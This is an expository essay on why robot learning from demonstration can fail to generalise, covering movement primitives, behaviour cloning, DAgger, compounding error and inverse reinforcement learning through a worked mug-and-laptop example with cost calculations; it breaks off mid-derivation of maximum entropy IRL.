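# Why learning from demonstration can fail to generalise when the demonstrator's reasons are not modelled

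## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

Learning from demonstration is any method by which a machine learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. Roboticists use it because showing is often easier than programming. Few people could write down the rules for carrying a cup across a room well, though almost anyone can do it. The recording contains the person's movements but not the reasons for them, so a machine that copies the movements can go wrong when the scene changes.

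Suppose a person carries a mug of coffee from one end of a desk to the other, swinging it in a wide arc around a laptop in the middle. A robot arm records the motion and can repeat it exactly. If someone then moves the laptop directly under the arc, the recording alone doesn't determine whether the robot should repeat the motion or take a different path.

Most people would answer that it should go around the laptop in its new place. That assumes the arc was meant to keep coffee off the laptop, but the recording doesn't show the reason for the arc. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses nearly the same scene and lists several possible reasons for a single such motion: the person may have wanted to keep the mug close to someone at the table, to avoid the laptop, or both, or may simply have liked curved paths.

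### Copying a motion and inferring a purpose

A trajectory is the sequence of positions the mug moves through. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, including situations that didn't arise in the demonstration. The setting is everything outside the learner that can change between demonstration and use, such as the laptop, where the mug has to end up, the people nearby, or the physics (a heavier mug, a wet desk).

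The crudest way to copy a demonstration is to replay its trajectory. A movement primitive is a little more flexible. It is a compact encoding of the motion that the robot can adjust to new start and end points, so if the coaster moves ten centimetres, the arc still reaches it. These encodings can be very small. *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) represents each path across a kitchen table as a smooth curve between two fixed ends, so paths differ only in the two coordinates of the curve's middle control point.

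Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's policy directly. The machine receives pairs of observations and actions, such as a camera image and the matching hand movement, and adjusts its own policy until its predictions match what the person did. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an ordinary regression problem, in which one collects demonstrations, chooses a model and a measure of mismatch, and minimises that mismatch. None of these steps identifies the laptop as something to avoid. If the laptop appears in the images, the policy may come to depend on it, but only in whatever way the training examples happen to determine.

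The alternative starts from a reward function, a score for states or trajectories that represents what the demonstrator wants. For the mug, it might subtract many points for each moment the coffee spends near the laptop and a few for each extra centimetre of travel. The measured properties that enter the score (distance to the laptop, length of the path, tilt of the mug) are its features. In reinforcement learning, a machine starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older name from control theory, inverse optimal control. Control theory uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Once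 the robot has a reward function, it can replan by searching for the trajectory that scores best with the laptop in its current position.

### What "the reason" can mean

The phrase "the reason for a motion" is loose. Sometimes it refers to the goal, meaning which object goes where. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019), a paper about robots that learn from videos of a cook, argues that a robot can often complete a task without following every action in the demonstration, and that the goal or intention behind the demonstration matters more.

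A robot that has not learned the goal behind a demonstration can fail when the target moves or when different objects have to fill the same role. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) imagine a person who teaches a robot to pack a paintbrush and a sketchbook for an art class. Next time, the supplies are modelling clay and an easel. A robot that has learned "pack the paintbrush" does not know what to pack, and one that chooses by appearance may take a dish scrubber, which looks more like a paintbrush than clay does. A demonstration with the paintbrush alone would look the same whether the person meant "pack for art class" or "set aside painting supplies", but under the second goal the robot should leave the clay out of the bag.

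People who share a goal can still move differently. Angelov and colleagues asked demonstrators to guide a robot arm holding a pepper shaker from one corner of a table to the opposite one, past glasses, plates, bowls and utensils. Each demonstrator played one of three types: the careful type tried to keep away from every object, the normal type avoided only cups, and the aggressive type took the shortest path. All three types moved the pepper to the same place, but they differed in what they avoided and how much extra distance they accepted to avoid it.

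Driving involves many such trade-offs at once. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They add that they drive competently but could not confidently write down how much each of these counts. Even in the simulated coffee handover of Hwang and colleagues, which has five features, a person may seek, avoid or ignore each one. That makes 242 distinct preferences, excluding the case where the person ignores all five.

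Trade-offs can stay hidden until someone rearranges the desk so that the robot has to give something up, because the detour is now very long or the only way around the laptop leads over a colleague's lap. Swapping one object for another can have the same effect. Amin and colleagues point out that a robot may take the coffee demonstration to mean "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from electronics. Both readings call for the same behaviour with this mug and this laptop, but they call for different behaviour if a phone replaces the laptop or the robot carries a stapler instead of the mug.

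The demonstrator's circumstances can also shape a motion, even when they are not part of the goal. In the experiment behind *Motion Reasoning*, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers teach robots to use inference to complete complex tasks*, a cracker box, a mustard bottle and a sugar box blocked the cook's way to the tomato soup and Spam. A cook who moves the sugar box to reach the soup doesn't care where the sugar box ends up. *Motion Reasoning* therefore describes a system designed not to treat every movement of an object as intentional. A robot that only copied the cook's motions would repeat the clearing movements even if the boxes were gone.

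Similarly, someone with a folder under one arm may push the mug along the desk instead of lifting it, but a robot with a free gripper doesn't need to. The demonstrator's body matters too. As Gammelli and colleagues note, the best policy for the expert may not be the best for a machine with a different shape, dynamics or abilities. A false belief is harder to detect. If the person took the wide arc because they thought the mug was full when it was empty, moving the furniture around won't reveal the mistake. It can be detected only when the robot, or whoever uses it later, has information that the demonstrator lacked.

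### The argument against copying alone

The argument has five steps. Some are true by logic or definition, and others depend on facts about people and machines. Here, "purpose" includes both the goal and the trade-offs. The setting includes the demonstrator's circumstances, even those a camera does not record.

1. What a person does depends on both the purpose and the setting. This is an empirical claim, though a safe one. The careful and the aggressive demonstrators took different paths across the same table. A driver with steady habits meets a different pattern of traffic on each trip, which is why, as Abbeel and Ng remark, blindly following an expert's trajectory would not work on a highway.

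2. A demonstration fixes only the joint result of the two. This is a matter of logic. If two things together produce an outcome, the outcome alone need not determine either of them, just as the number ten doesn't reveal which two numbers someone added to get it. Demonstrations in several settings narrow the choice, though they may not close it.

3. A copier keeps the result when the setting changes. For a replayed trajectory this is true by definition, and for a movement primitive it is true of the general shape of the path. For behaviour cloning it is an empirical question, because a cloned policy responds to what the camera picks up. If the laptop stood in one place in every training example, the data give no ground for connecting the arc with the laptop. If it stood in fifty places, the policy may have absorbed the connection without any explicit model of why it exists. Bagnell is careful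 on this point: methods that learn fixed trajectories have a limited ability to generalise, yet a library of trajectories can generalise very broadly if the robot selects and blends them cleverly.

4. Therefore the copied behaviour can be wrong in the new setting. The inference is sound, but "can" is a weak word and is compatible with "hardly ever". If the laptop goes up on a shelf, the old arc is a harmless detour. If it ends up under the arc, the coffee passes over the keyboard. How often changes of the harmful sort occur is an empirical matter.

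5. A learner that holds the purpose can recompute the behaviour. This holds by logic on three conditions: the reward function is right, its features still make sense in the new setting, and the planner is good enough to find the best trajectory. Whether a machine can meet those conditions from demonstrations is an empirical question, and the argument is most exposed here. Amin and colleagues, who build reward-learning systems themselves, warn that a reward function trained on scenes with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to scenes with modelling clay.

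Copying can also fail when the setting hasn't changed, but such failures are poor evidence for this argument. Bagnell describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. When a small error takes it away from the middle of the road, it sees images that rarely came up while the person drove, so it makes worse errors. The number of mistakes can grow with the square of the drive's length instead of in proportion to it. With ordinary supervised learning, the program averaged three or four failures per lap, and more data of the same kind did not fix the problem. The remedy was to let the program drive, have the teacher supply the right steering angle, without any reasons, for each situation it got into, and add those corrections to the training data. Failures soon fell to nearly zero per lap with the same number of examples.

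### How far a reward function transfers

Since the field began, researchers have hoped that a demonstrator's purpose will carry over to new situations where the motion does not. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in how actions turn into outcomes, can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function remains as applicable as before. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a certain intersection and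 can fail at intersections the expert never visited, whereas a robot that has learned to prefer higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through unfamiliar streets. For robot arms, *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control* describes an estimated cost function's ability to generalise to a new arrangement of obstacles as the key advantage over estimating a policy directly.

These are reasons to expect transfer, not measurements of it. Abbeel and Ng called the claim a "presupposition" on which all of reinforcement learning rests. Their algorithm has a narrower guarantee. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and looks for a policy that accumulates about as much of each feature, on average, as the expert does. If the match is close, the policy does nearly as well as the expert on the true reward, whatever the true weights are. So the algorithm can succeed without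 finding those weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may not find them. The guarantee holds on the road where the expert drove, but it does not extend to a road where the wrong weights would favour a different route from the true ones.

Ng and Russell's claim is most plausible for the true reward function, but a robot has only an inferred one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under a wide class of assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, a learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to even slightly different dynamics.

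Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a more modest case for inferring rewards. He says the hope is that inverse reinforcement learning gives a good inductive bias, meaning a built-in leaning toward some of the answers that fit the data over others. The machine may then need fewer demonstrations and generalise a little further than a cloned policy would. He also notes that most work in the field is meant to produce good behaviour within a narrow domain, and that the few algorithms built for test conditions unlike those in training are designed for fairly small differences.

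One reply to Shah was that this undersells reward learning. Suppose a person alternates equally between two behaviours, and the machine can predict the details of only the first. A cloned policy will try both and do the second badly, whereas a reward learner can settle on the first, since the person's choices are evidence that it earns a decent reward.

Shah's version may be enough for the mug. Moving the laptop thirty centimetres is a small change, and a modest bias toward explaining the arc by the laptop would handle it. Replacing the laptop with a violin is harder, because the robot then needs a reward function whose features apply to more than laptops. The right reward would transfer to the violin, but that only helps if the robot has inferred it.

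## What a copied motion does when the scene changes

A robot without a reward function must still act when the coaster or the laptop moves. If it stored the demonstration as a movement primitive, its motion follows a formula, so we can see exactly what carries over to the new scene.

### How a movement primitive works

The best-known kind is the dynamic movement primitive. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, a survey of more than 700 papers, trace it to the physics of a spring and a damper. The hand behaves like a weight on a spring that pulls it toward the goal, while a learned push bends its path into the demonstrated shape. Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration*, use this pair of equations for each coordinate of the hand:

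τ·dv/dt = K(g − x) − D·v − K(g − x₀)·s + K·f(s)

τ·dx/dt = v

Here x is the hand's position, v its velocity (scaled by τ), x₀ the start and g the goal. The term K(g − x) is a spring that pulls harder the farther the hand is from the goal, and K sets its stiffness. The term D·v is a brake, and engineers choose D so that the hand settles on the goal without oscillating. A larger τ slows the motion without changing its path.

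The phase, s, replaces clock time. It starts at 1 and decays toward 0 according to τ·ds/dt = −α·s, where α is a constant. The forcing term f(s), which is the learned part, is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, each covering its own stretch of the phase. The sum is multiplied by s, so it fades out by the end. After that only the spring and the brake are left, so the hand arrives at g whatever the weights are. The remaining term, −K(g − x₀)·s, cancels the spring at the first instant, when x = x₀ and s = 1, so that the hand doesn't lurch.

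One demonstration is enough to learn the weights. The program records the hand's position over time, computes velocity and acceleration, and solves the first equation for f at each moment. It then fits the weights to those values by linear regression. To reuse the motion, the program keeps the weights, puts in a new start and goal, resets s to 1 and runs the equations forward.

An earlier form of the equation multiplied f by (g − x₀), and Pastor and colleagues list three faults in it. If the start and goal coincide, the learned push vanishes and the hand does not move. If they nearly coincide, a small change in the goal can produce enormous accelerations. If the goal moves to the other side of the start, the motion is mirrored. These faults matter for a mug on a desk because it starts and ends at about the same height. If the coaster were slightly lower than the starting point instead of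 slightly higher, the lift would become a dip.

The revised form worked well on a real robot arm. After a person demonstrated grasping a bottle, pouring, withdrawing the bottle and releasing it, the robot poured water into cups in other positions. The experimenters chose the sequence of movements by hand and set the goal for each one.

### The nearest trajectory that reaches the new goal

Dragan, Muelling and colleagues (2015), in *Movement Primitives via Optimization*, showed that a movement primitive adapts a demonstration to a new start and goal by selecting, from all the trajectories with that start and goal, the one closest to the demonstration. Which trajectory is closest depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the difference between two trajectories.

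Suppose a motion has five waypoints, and the goal moves by 12 cm while the start stays fixed. If the norm is the sum of the squared distances the waypoints move, it is smallest when only the last waypoint shifts, so the hand makes a sudden 12 cm jump at the end. A norm on velocities instead sums the squared changes in the steps between neighbouring waypoints. This sum is 12² = 144 for the jump, but 4 × 3² = 36, the minimum, when the change is spread evenly over the four steps. The waypoints then shift by 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 cm.

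The standard primitive applies the velocity norm to the path of a moving target, measured in 1 − s, rather than to the hand's own path in clock time. The proof in Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), first rewrites the equation so that the spring pulls the hand toward this moving target instead of a fixed goal. The target travels along the straight line from start to goal at a constant rate in 1 − s, plus a deviation that comes from f. When the end points change, the line changes but the deviation stays the same, which is exactly the result of minimising the velocity norm.

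The moving target shifts by 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 cm at five equally spaced values of the phase, s. The phase changes quickly at first and slowly later. If s shrinks by a factor of e in each quarter of the motion, the target has shifted by about 0, 7.6, 10.4, 11.4 and 11.8 cm at the start and after each successive quarter.

The second step of the proof concerns the hand, which follows the target through the spring and the brake. The hand's path is also the closest one to the demonstration, but under a different norm that depends on the spring and brake settings. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) state more briefly that the primitive uses the same norm as common trajectory optimisers, which is true of the target but not, in general, of the hand.

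Under either norm, the calculation uses only the demonstration and the new end points. If the demonstrated arc bulged 20 cm to the right of the straight line between its end points, the adapted target bulges 20 cm to the right of the new line, wherever the laptop is.

### What later variants add

Researchers have extended the basic primitive in several directions, and in each case some person supplies a piece of the missing purpose.

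The most direct extension is an obstacle term, which Pastor and colleagues implement as a push that turns the hand's velocity away from an obstacle and fades as the hand's heading turns away from it. In their test, the robot placed a red cup on a green coaster that moved after the motion had begun, while avoiding a blue ball. A camera system found the coaster and the ball by colour, but the engineers decided which was the goal and which the obstacle. The thesis adds that such terms react only to the hand's current position, and that harder layouts need a planner that considers the whole trajectory.

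A robot can avoid an obstacle and still fail to do what the demonstrator wanted. Mao, Baras and colleagues (2016), in *Co-active Learning to Adapt Humanoid Movement for Manipulation*, had a Baxter robot learn to carry a bottle and then put a bowl in its way. The copied motion failed to avoid the bowl. A planner that treated the bowl as an obstacle took the bottle over the top, but the bottle leaked and water went into the bowl, so the robot needed to go around. The planner maximises a reward with terms for staying close to the copied motion, moving smoothly and responding to surrounding objects. A user corrects the robot by showing a somewhat better trajectory, not necessarily the best one, and the program adjusts the weights of the reward. After a few corrections the robot went around the bowl, even when the bowl stood somewhere else. The program learned the purpose from the user's corrections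 and expressed it through reward terms that the engineers had supplied.

A learned norm changes how the robot adapts a motion to new end points. Dragan and colleagues let the user demonstrate the same motion with several different end points, and the program looks for a norm under which each demonstration is the nearest version of the others. The thesis reports a test with nine pointing gestures on a robot arm, six for training and three held out. The learned norm reproduced the held-out gestures with significantly less error than the default one. The user has taught the robot how to adapt a gesture, which a single demonstration can't do, but the norm still measures only how trajectories differ from each other. Someone has to write a separate cost function to account for obstacles.

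Probabilistic primitives store a distribution over trajectories, learned from several demonstrations. As Paraschos et al. explain, the robot adapts by conditioning that distribution on a new target, keeping only the trajectories that reach it and weighting them by how likely they were. The same operation works for points along the way. The spread of the demonstrations is useful evidence, and Mao and colleagues treat the parts that vary most as the parts the robot is freest to change. But if the laptop never moved, the demonstrations will vary little near it whether people were avoiding it or following a habit. Someone also still has to choose the points the new motion must pass through.

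Task-parameterised primitives make the encoding depend on measured quantities, such as the positions of chosen objects. If an engineer has already guessed that the laptop matters and included its position, and the demonstrator carried the mug past laptops in many places, the arc can move with the laptop.

### Copying and replanning with numbers

The mug shows how much is at stake. Let d be the sideways detour in centimetres, positive to the right of the straight line and negative to the left. Let p be the laptop's position on the same scale. Suppose the person's cost is

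d² + 40·max(0, 30 − |d − p|)

The first part penalises long detours. The second adds a penalty of 40 points for every centimetre the mug is closer than 30 cm to the laptop. A robot would have to infer the 40 from what the person does, but here it is known.

In the demonstration the laptop sits on the line, so p = 0, and a wall blocks the left side. For detours between 0 and 30 cm the cost is d² + 40(30 − d), which is lowest at d = 20. The person accepts a gap of 20 cm instead of 30 cm because the last ten centimetres of clearance aren't worth the extra detour. When the scene changes, the robot that copies the motion keeps d = 20, while the robot that replans has the cost function and uses it to find the new best d.

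| Scene | Copy (d = 20) | Straight line (d = 0) | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: p = 0, wall on the left | 800 | 1,200 | 800 (d = 20) |
| Laptop gone | 400 | 0 | 0 (d = 0) |
| Laptop 10 cm to the right, wall gone | 1,200 | 800 | 400 (d = −20) |
| Laptop 10 cm to the left, wall gone | 400 | 800 | 400 (d = 20) |
| Coaster 12 cm to the left, laptop not moved, wall gone | 1,040 | 960 | 560 (d = −20) |

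If the laptop is gone, copying the demonstrated arc only wastes some effort. If the laptop has moved 10 cm to the right, the copied arc carries the coffee within 10 cm of it, and the robot would do better to ignore the demonstration and go straight. Replanning sends the mug around the left, a path the person never showed because the wall was in the way. If the wall were still there, the straight line would be the best choice.

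In the last row, the laptop stays where it was and the coaster moves 12 cm to the left. This moves the middle of the straight line 6 cm to the left, so the laptop is now 6 cm to the right of it. The primitive adapts to the coaster's new position as designed, but it keeps its 20 cm bulge and produces a worse path than the straight line.

Copying works in one case here, when the laptop moves 10 cm to the left and the old detour is still the best one. A tester who tried only that change would conclude that the copy generalises.

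Replanning can also fail, even with the right cost function. With the laptop 10 cm to the right, the cost rises in both directions from d = 20, reaching 1,300 at d = 10 before it falls toward the better path on the left. A planner that starts from the demonstration and makes only small improvements would stay at d = 20, where the cost is 1,200, just as the copier does. The same problem occurred in the thesis's simulated tests of reaching for an object in clutter. A planner that works by small improvements solved at most about 75 per cent of the problems in up to 20 seconds. A planner that searches by random sampling solved 90 per cent in that time, though its paths were longer.

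### Small mistakes that grow

The copier in the table follows the arc perfectly, but the arc is wrong for the scene. Behaviour cloning can also fail when the scene has not changed but the policy drifts off the demonstrated path. This is compounding error, the problem in the racing game that Bagnell describes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, the task lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. A mistake can come at any step and may spoil every step after it, so the policy's expected total penalty can be as much as T²ε higher than the expert's. With one error per thousand decisions and a task of 100 steps, the extra penalty can reach 10, compared with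 about 0.1 if errors didn't compound. The bound is tight in the sense that, in some problems, the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

The remedy that worked in the racing game was to have the teacher correct the program's own driving. This method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues repeat the cycle several times, each time training a new policy on all the data so far, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

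The policy now trains on the situations it reaches, which lowers the bound on the extra cost from T²ε to roughly uTε, where T is the length of the task. In the new bound, ε is the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake does lasting damage, u can grow with T, and the improvement may disappear.

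In DAgger, the expert gives only an action for each situation, so the learner isn't told the purpose behind it. The algorithm doesn't use the true cost. Its guarantee holds for any cost function between 0 and 1, so there is no need to identify the expert's. In one of the paper's tests, on the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with a built-in objective, but the learner received only the program's chosen actions.

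The corrections may contain extra evidence about the demonstrator's reasons. If the mug drifts toward the laptop, a person who worries about the keyboard will probably steer away harder than a person who just likes curved paths. DAgger treats both corrections as more actions to copy. If the laptop stays in one place throughout training, the policy learns to return to the same arc after a slip. When the laptop is then moved, the robot will still return to that arc and carry the coffee past the laptop's new position. Moving the laptop between training runs would help, but so would moving it between ordinary demonstrations.

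### When cloning is enough

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and recent theory shows when cloning can do better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action low probability. They found that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), this result requires the total cost to stay within a fixed range and the policy to use the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, cloning matches the best guarantee available even to methods that can question the expert during training.

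That is encouraging for programs that choose among separate options, such as chess moves or words, but less so for robot arms, whose actions vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The result covers learned policies that are smooth and deterministic, or that add the same random noise everywhere. In the proof, the learner faces two possible versions of the physics, each with its own expert, and can't tell from the demonstrations which is real. Small errors grow exponentially in one of the two, whatever policy the learner picks. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control led to larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than any learned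 policy.

The theorem also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the learner has only the demonstrations and can't try anything out. Inferring a reward doesn't solve this problem, because the learner still doesn't know the physics. A robot that replans with a good model of its own arm is better off because of the model, not the reward.

Simchowitz and colleagues also describe two remedies. Plain cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, a common practice called action chunking, did better in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on both ideas and reports exponential gains from chunking and from collecting data off the expert's usual path.

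More demonstrations help less when the learner can't represent what the expert does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) uses simulated walking bodies to study learners that see only part of what the expert sees. Cloning got markedly worse as the tasks got longer. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little such effect, but in those the learner could in principle match the expert. The paper suggests that the learner's inability to match the expert, rather than a shortage of data, may be the deeper source of compounding error. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a 2026 result that learning from a fixed set of demonstrations can run into a similar limit even when the task is a single decision and errors have no time to build up. In the mug example, the missing information might be that the mug is full or that the laptop belongs to someone else.

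Cloning also falls short when the expert is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that feedback on the learner's own attempts then allows better guarantees than a fixed recording, though its experiments involve arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, not robots.

The guarantees for cloning mean that the policy does about as well as the expert in the expert's own setting. In the analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues, the robot runs under the same physics and from the same range of starting points as in the demonstrations. A perfect clone by this standard could still be the 1,200-point path in the table. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that low error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee success on the robot, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. It advises checking coverage and training choices before blaming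 supervised learning itself for failures, and it distinguishes variety in places and objects from repetition under the same conditions. A thousand recordings of the mug passing the same laptop in the same place are repetition. Even varied recordings could teach a cloned policy to respond to something else in the picture that happens to move with the laptop.

*Learning When to Stop* considers a learner with data from two environments whose physics may differ in any way, and gives guarantees for a policy that may stop instead of carrying on. A robot that stopped when it reached the rearranged desk would keep the coffee off the laptop, but it wouldn't finish delivering the mug.

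## Inferring a reward through a model of the human

The robot that replanned around the laptop already had the person's cost function, including the penalty of 40 points for each centimetre too close, but a real robot sees only the demonstrated arc. To infer the penalty from the arc, it needs a list of things the person might care about and an assumption about how those concerns affect what people do.

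### From an arc to a number

The first step is to choose the features. Suppose an engineer keeps the two from the earlier cost function, the squared detour d² and the closeness to the laptop (how far the gap falls short of 30 cm), but leaves the weight on closeness, w, unknown. The cost is then d² + w × closeness.

The simplest model of the human assumes that the person always takes the path with the lowest penalty. In the demonstration, a detour of d cm, up to 30 cm, has a penalty of d² + w(30 − d), which is lowest at d = w/2.

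The program then scores each candidate weight w by how probable it makes the demonstration. Under this strict model, a candidate either predicts the arc exactly or rules it out. A weight of 10 predicts a detour of 5 cm, and a weight of 60 predicts 30 cm. The person's detour was 20 cm, so w = 40. The robot can replan with that weight whenever the laptop moves.

Even in this simple case, some demonstrations would reveal less about w. The best detour is 30 cm for any w of 60 or more, so a person who swung that wide would show only that w is at least 60. With many features, nobody can solve for the weights by hand. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most algorithms instead alternate between adjusting the weights and finding the best policy for them, until both stop changing.

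### Why the robot needs a model of the person

A better algorithm would still need a model of the human, because what the arc implies about the reward depends on what we assume about the person. If the person misjudges distances and always passes 5 cm closer to the laptop than intended, the 20 cm arc was an attempt at 25 cm, and w is 50. If the person swings every mug 20 cm to the right out of habit, the arc is no evidence about the laptop.

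Bayes' rule makes the dependence explicit:

P(reward | arc) ∝ P(arc | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is what the robot believed about the person's wants beforehand. The factor before it, the probability of the arc given what the person wants, is a model of the human. Without that model, the robot can't infer anything about the reward from the arc.

The assumption that people act optimally is also a model of the human, and it can fail when their behaviour varies slightly. If the same person carries the mug past the same laptop twice, with detours of 20 and 24 cm, no single w makes both detours optimal, so the program rejects every candidate value. A usable model has to allow for imperfect actions.

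### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng partly avoid the problem. Their expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the goal is only to match the expert's average feature totals. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when no choice of weights lets the expert outscore every policy in the collection by more than a tiny margin.

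The result is a collection of policies. A person can pick one, or the robot can choose among them at random, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

The experiment used a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five styles. One driver avoided collisions above all, another hit as many cars as possible, and a third stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The program imitated all five styles, and most of the reward weights it inferred made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful driver, +0.23 for the one who hit cars, and close to zero for the one who ignored them. This evidence is qualitative, since there was no true reward to compare with and a person chose the final policies by inspection.

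Matching the person's average feature values can produce odd behaviour. Suppose the features are closeness and sideways distance, not squared. A person who always takes the 20 cm detour averages 20 cm of distance and 10 cm of closeness. A robot that carries the coffee straight over the laptop on one trip in three, and swings 30 cm wide on the other two, has the same averages. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of those two features, the robot does just as well as the person. But if the person's cost contains d², as in the formula above, the robot's average cost is 1,000 points, compared with 800 for the person.

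*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) argues that many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can match the same totals, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no way to choose among them. It also criticises maximum margin planning, a related method that looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative, because such a reward often doesn't exist when the demonstrator is imperfect.

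### A noisily rational person

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(trajectory) = exp(β · reward) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β · reward) over all the trajectories the person could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person picks trajectories with higher reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches perfect rationality.

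Suppose w = 40 and the person could have gone straight, swung 20 cm or swung 30 cm. The costs are 1,200, 800 and 900. With β = 0.01, the three exponentials are e⁻¹², e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁹, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27. The person usually takes the best arc, sometimes swings too wide, and rarely goes straight. A 30 cm swing would count against w = 40 but would no longer refute it.

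The formula makes big mistakes less likely than small ones. It doesn't account for systematic errors, such as always passing too close. Experiments with incorrect human models test how much this matters.

### Keeping several rewards in play

The Bayesian approach dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a typical demonstration contains too little information to identify a single reward. Their program starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before the demonstration, and updates it with the noisily rational formula. They apply the formula to single actions instead of whole trajectories, so the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total future reward of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. A parameter α, which plays the same role as β, represents the robot's confidence in the demonstrator.

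The engineer can put background knowledge into the prior. If most places in a scene probably don't matter, the prior can favour rewards near zero. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, because whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

In the mug example, suppose the robot starts with three equally likely values of w: 0 (the person doesn't care about the laptop), 40 and 80. With β = 0.01 and the same three paths, the probability that the person chooses the 20 cm arc is 0.02 if w = 0, 0.72 if w = 40 and 0.05 if w = 80. After seeing that arc, the robot should assign the three values probabilities of about 2, 92 and 6 per cent. A second identical arc would raise the probability of w = 40 above 99 per cent if the two arcs were separate choices, but the robot would be overconfident if the person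 was just repeating the first out of habit.

With β = 0.001, the robot assumes a much more careless person and learns almost nothing from the same arc, which leaves the three candidates at about 30, 36 and 35 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot minimises its average loss by planning for the mean of the possible rewards. The mean w is about 42 for both values of β, so the robot plans a detour of about 21 cm either way. The plan alone doesn't show whether the robot has inferred the person's wishes with near certainty or is averaging between indifference and great concern.

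This approach takes a lot of computing time, because checking a candidate reward means working out the best behaviour under it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the work by moving through the candidates in small steps and updating the plan only when it stops being optimal. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) still described Bayesian methods as hard to scale and confined to fairly simple environments. Work on larger problems continues. For example, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a new sampler with PolicyWalk and a more scalable approximation on several control tasks.

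### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential formula differently. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the average feature totals match the demonstrator's. Of the probability distributions over trajectories that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the highest entropy. It is the most spread out, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. This distribution is given by the same noisily rational formula, but without a separate β, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight. In the mug example, the weight on d² is fixed at 1, so β has its own meaning.

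This derivation can obscure the method's psychological assumption. The robot uses the formula as its model of how the person chose, so if people err in some other way, the inference goes wrong however the formula was derived.

The program finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable by climbing the slope of the log-probability. Write the reward of a trajectory as θ·f, where f lists its feature totals and θ their weights. Then

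log P(demonstration) = β θ·f(demonstration) − log Z

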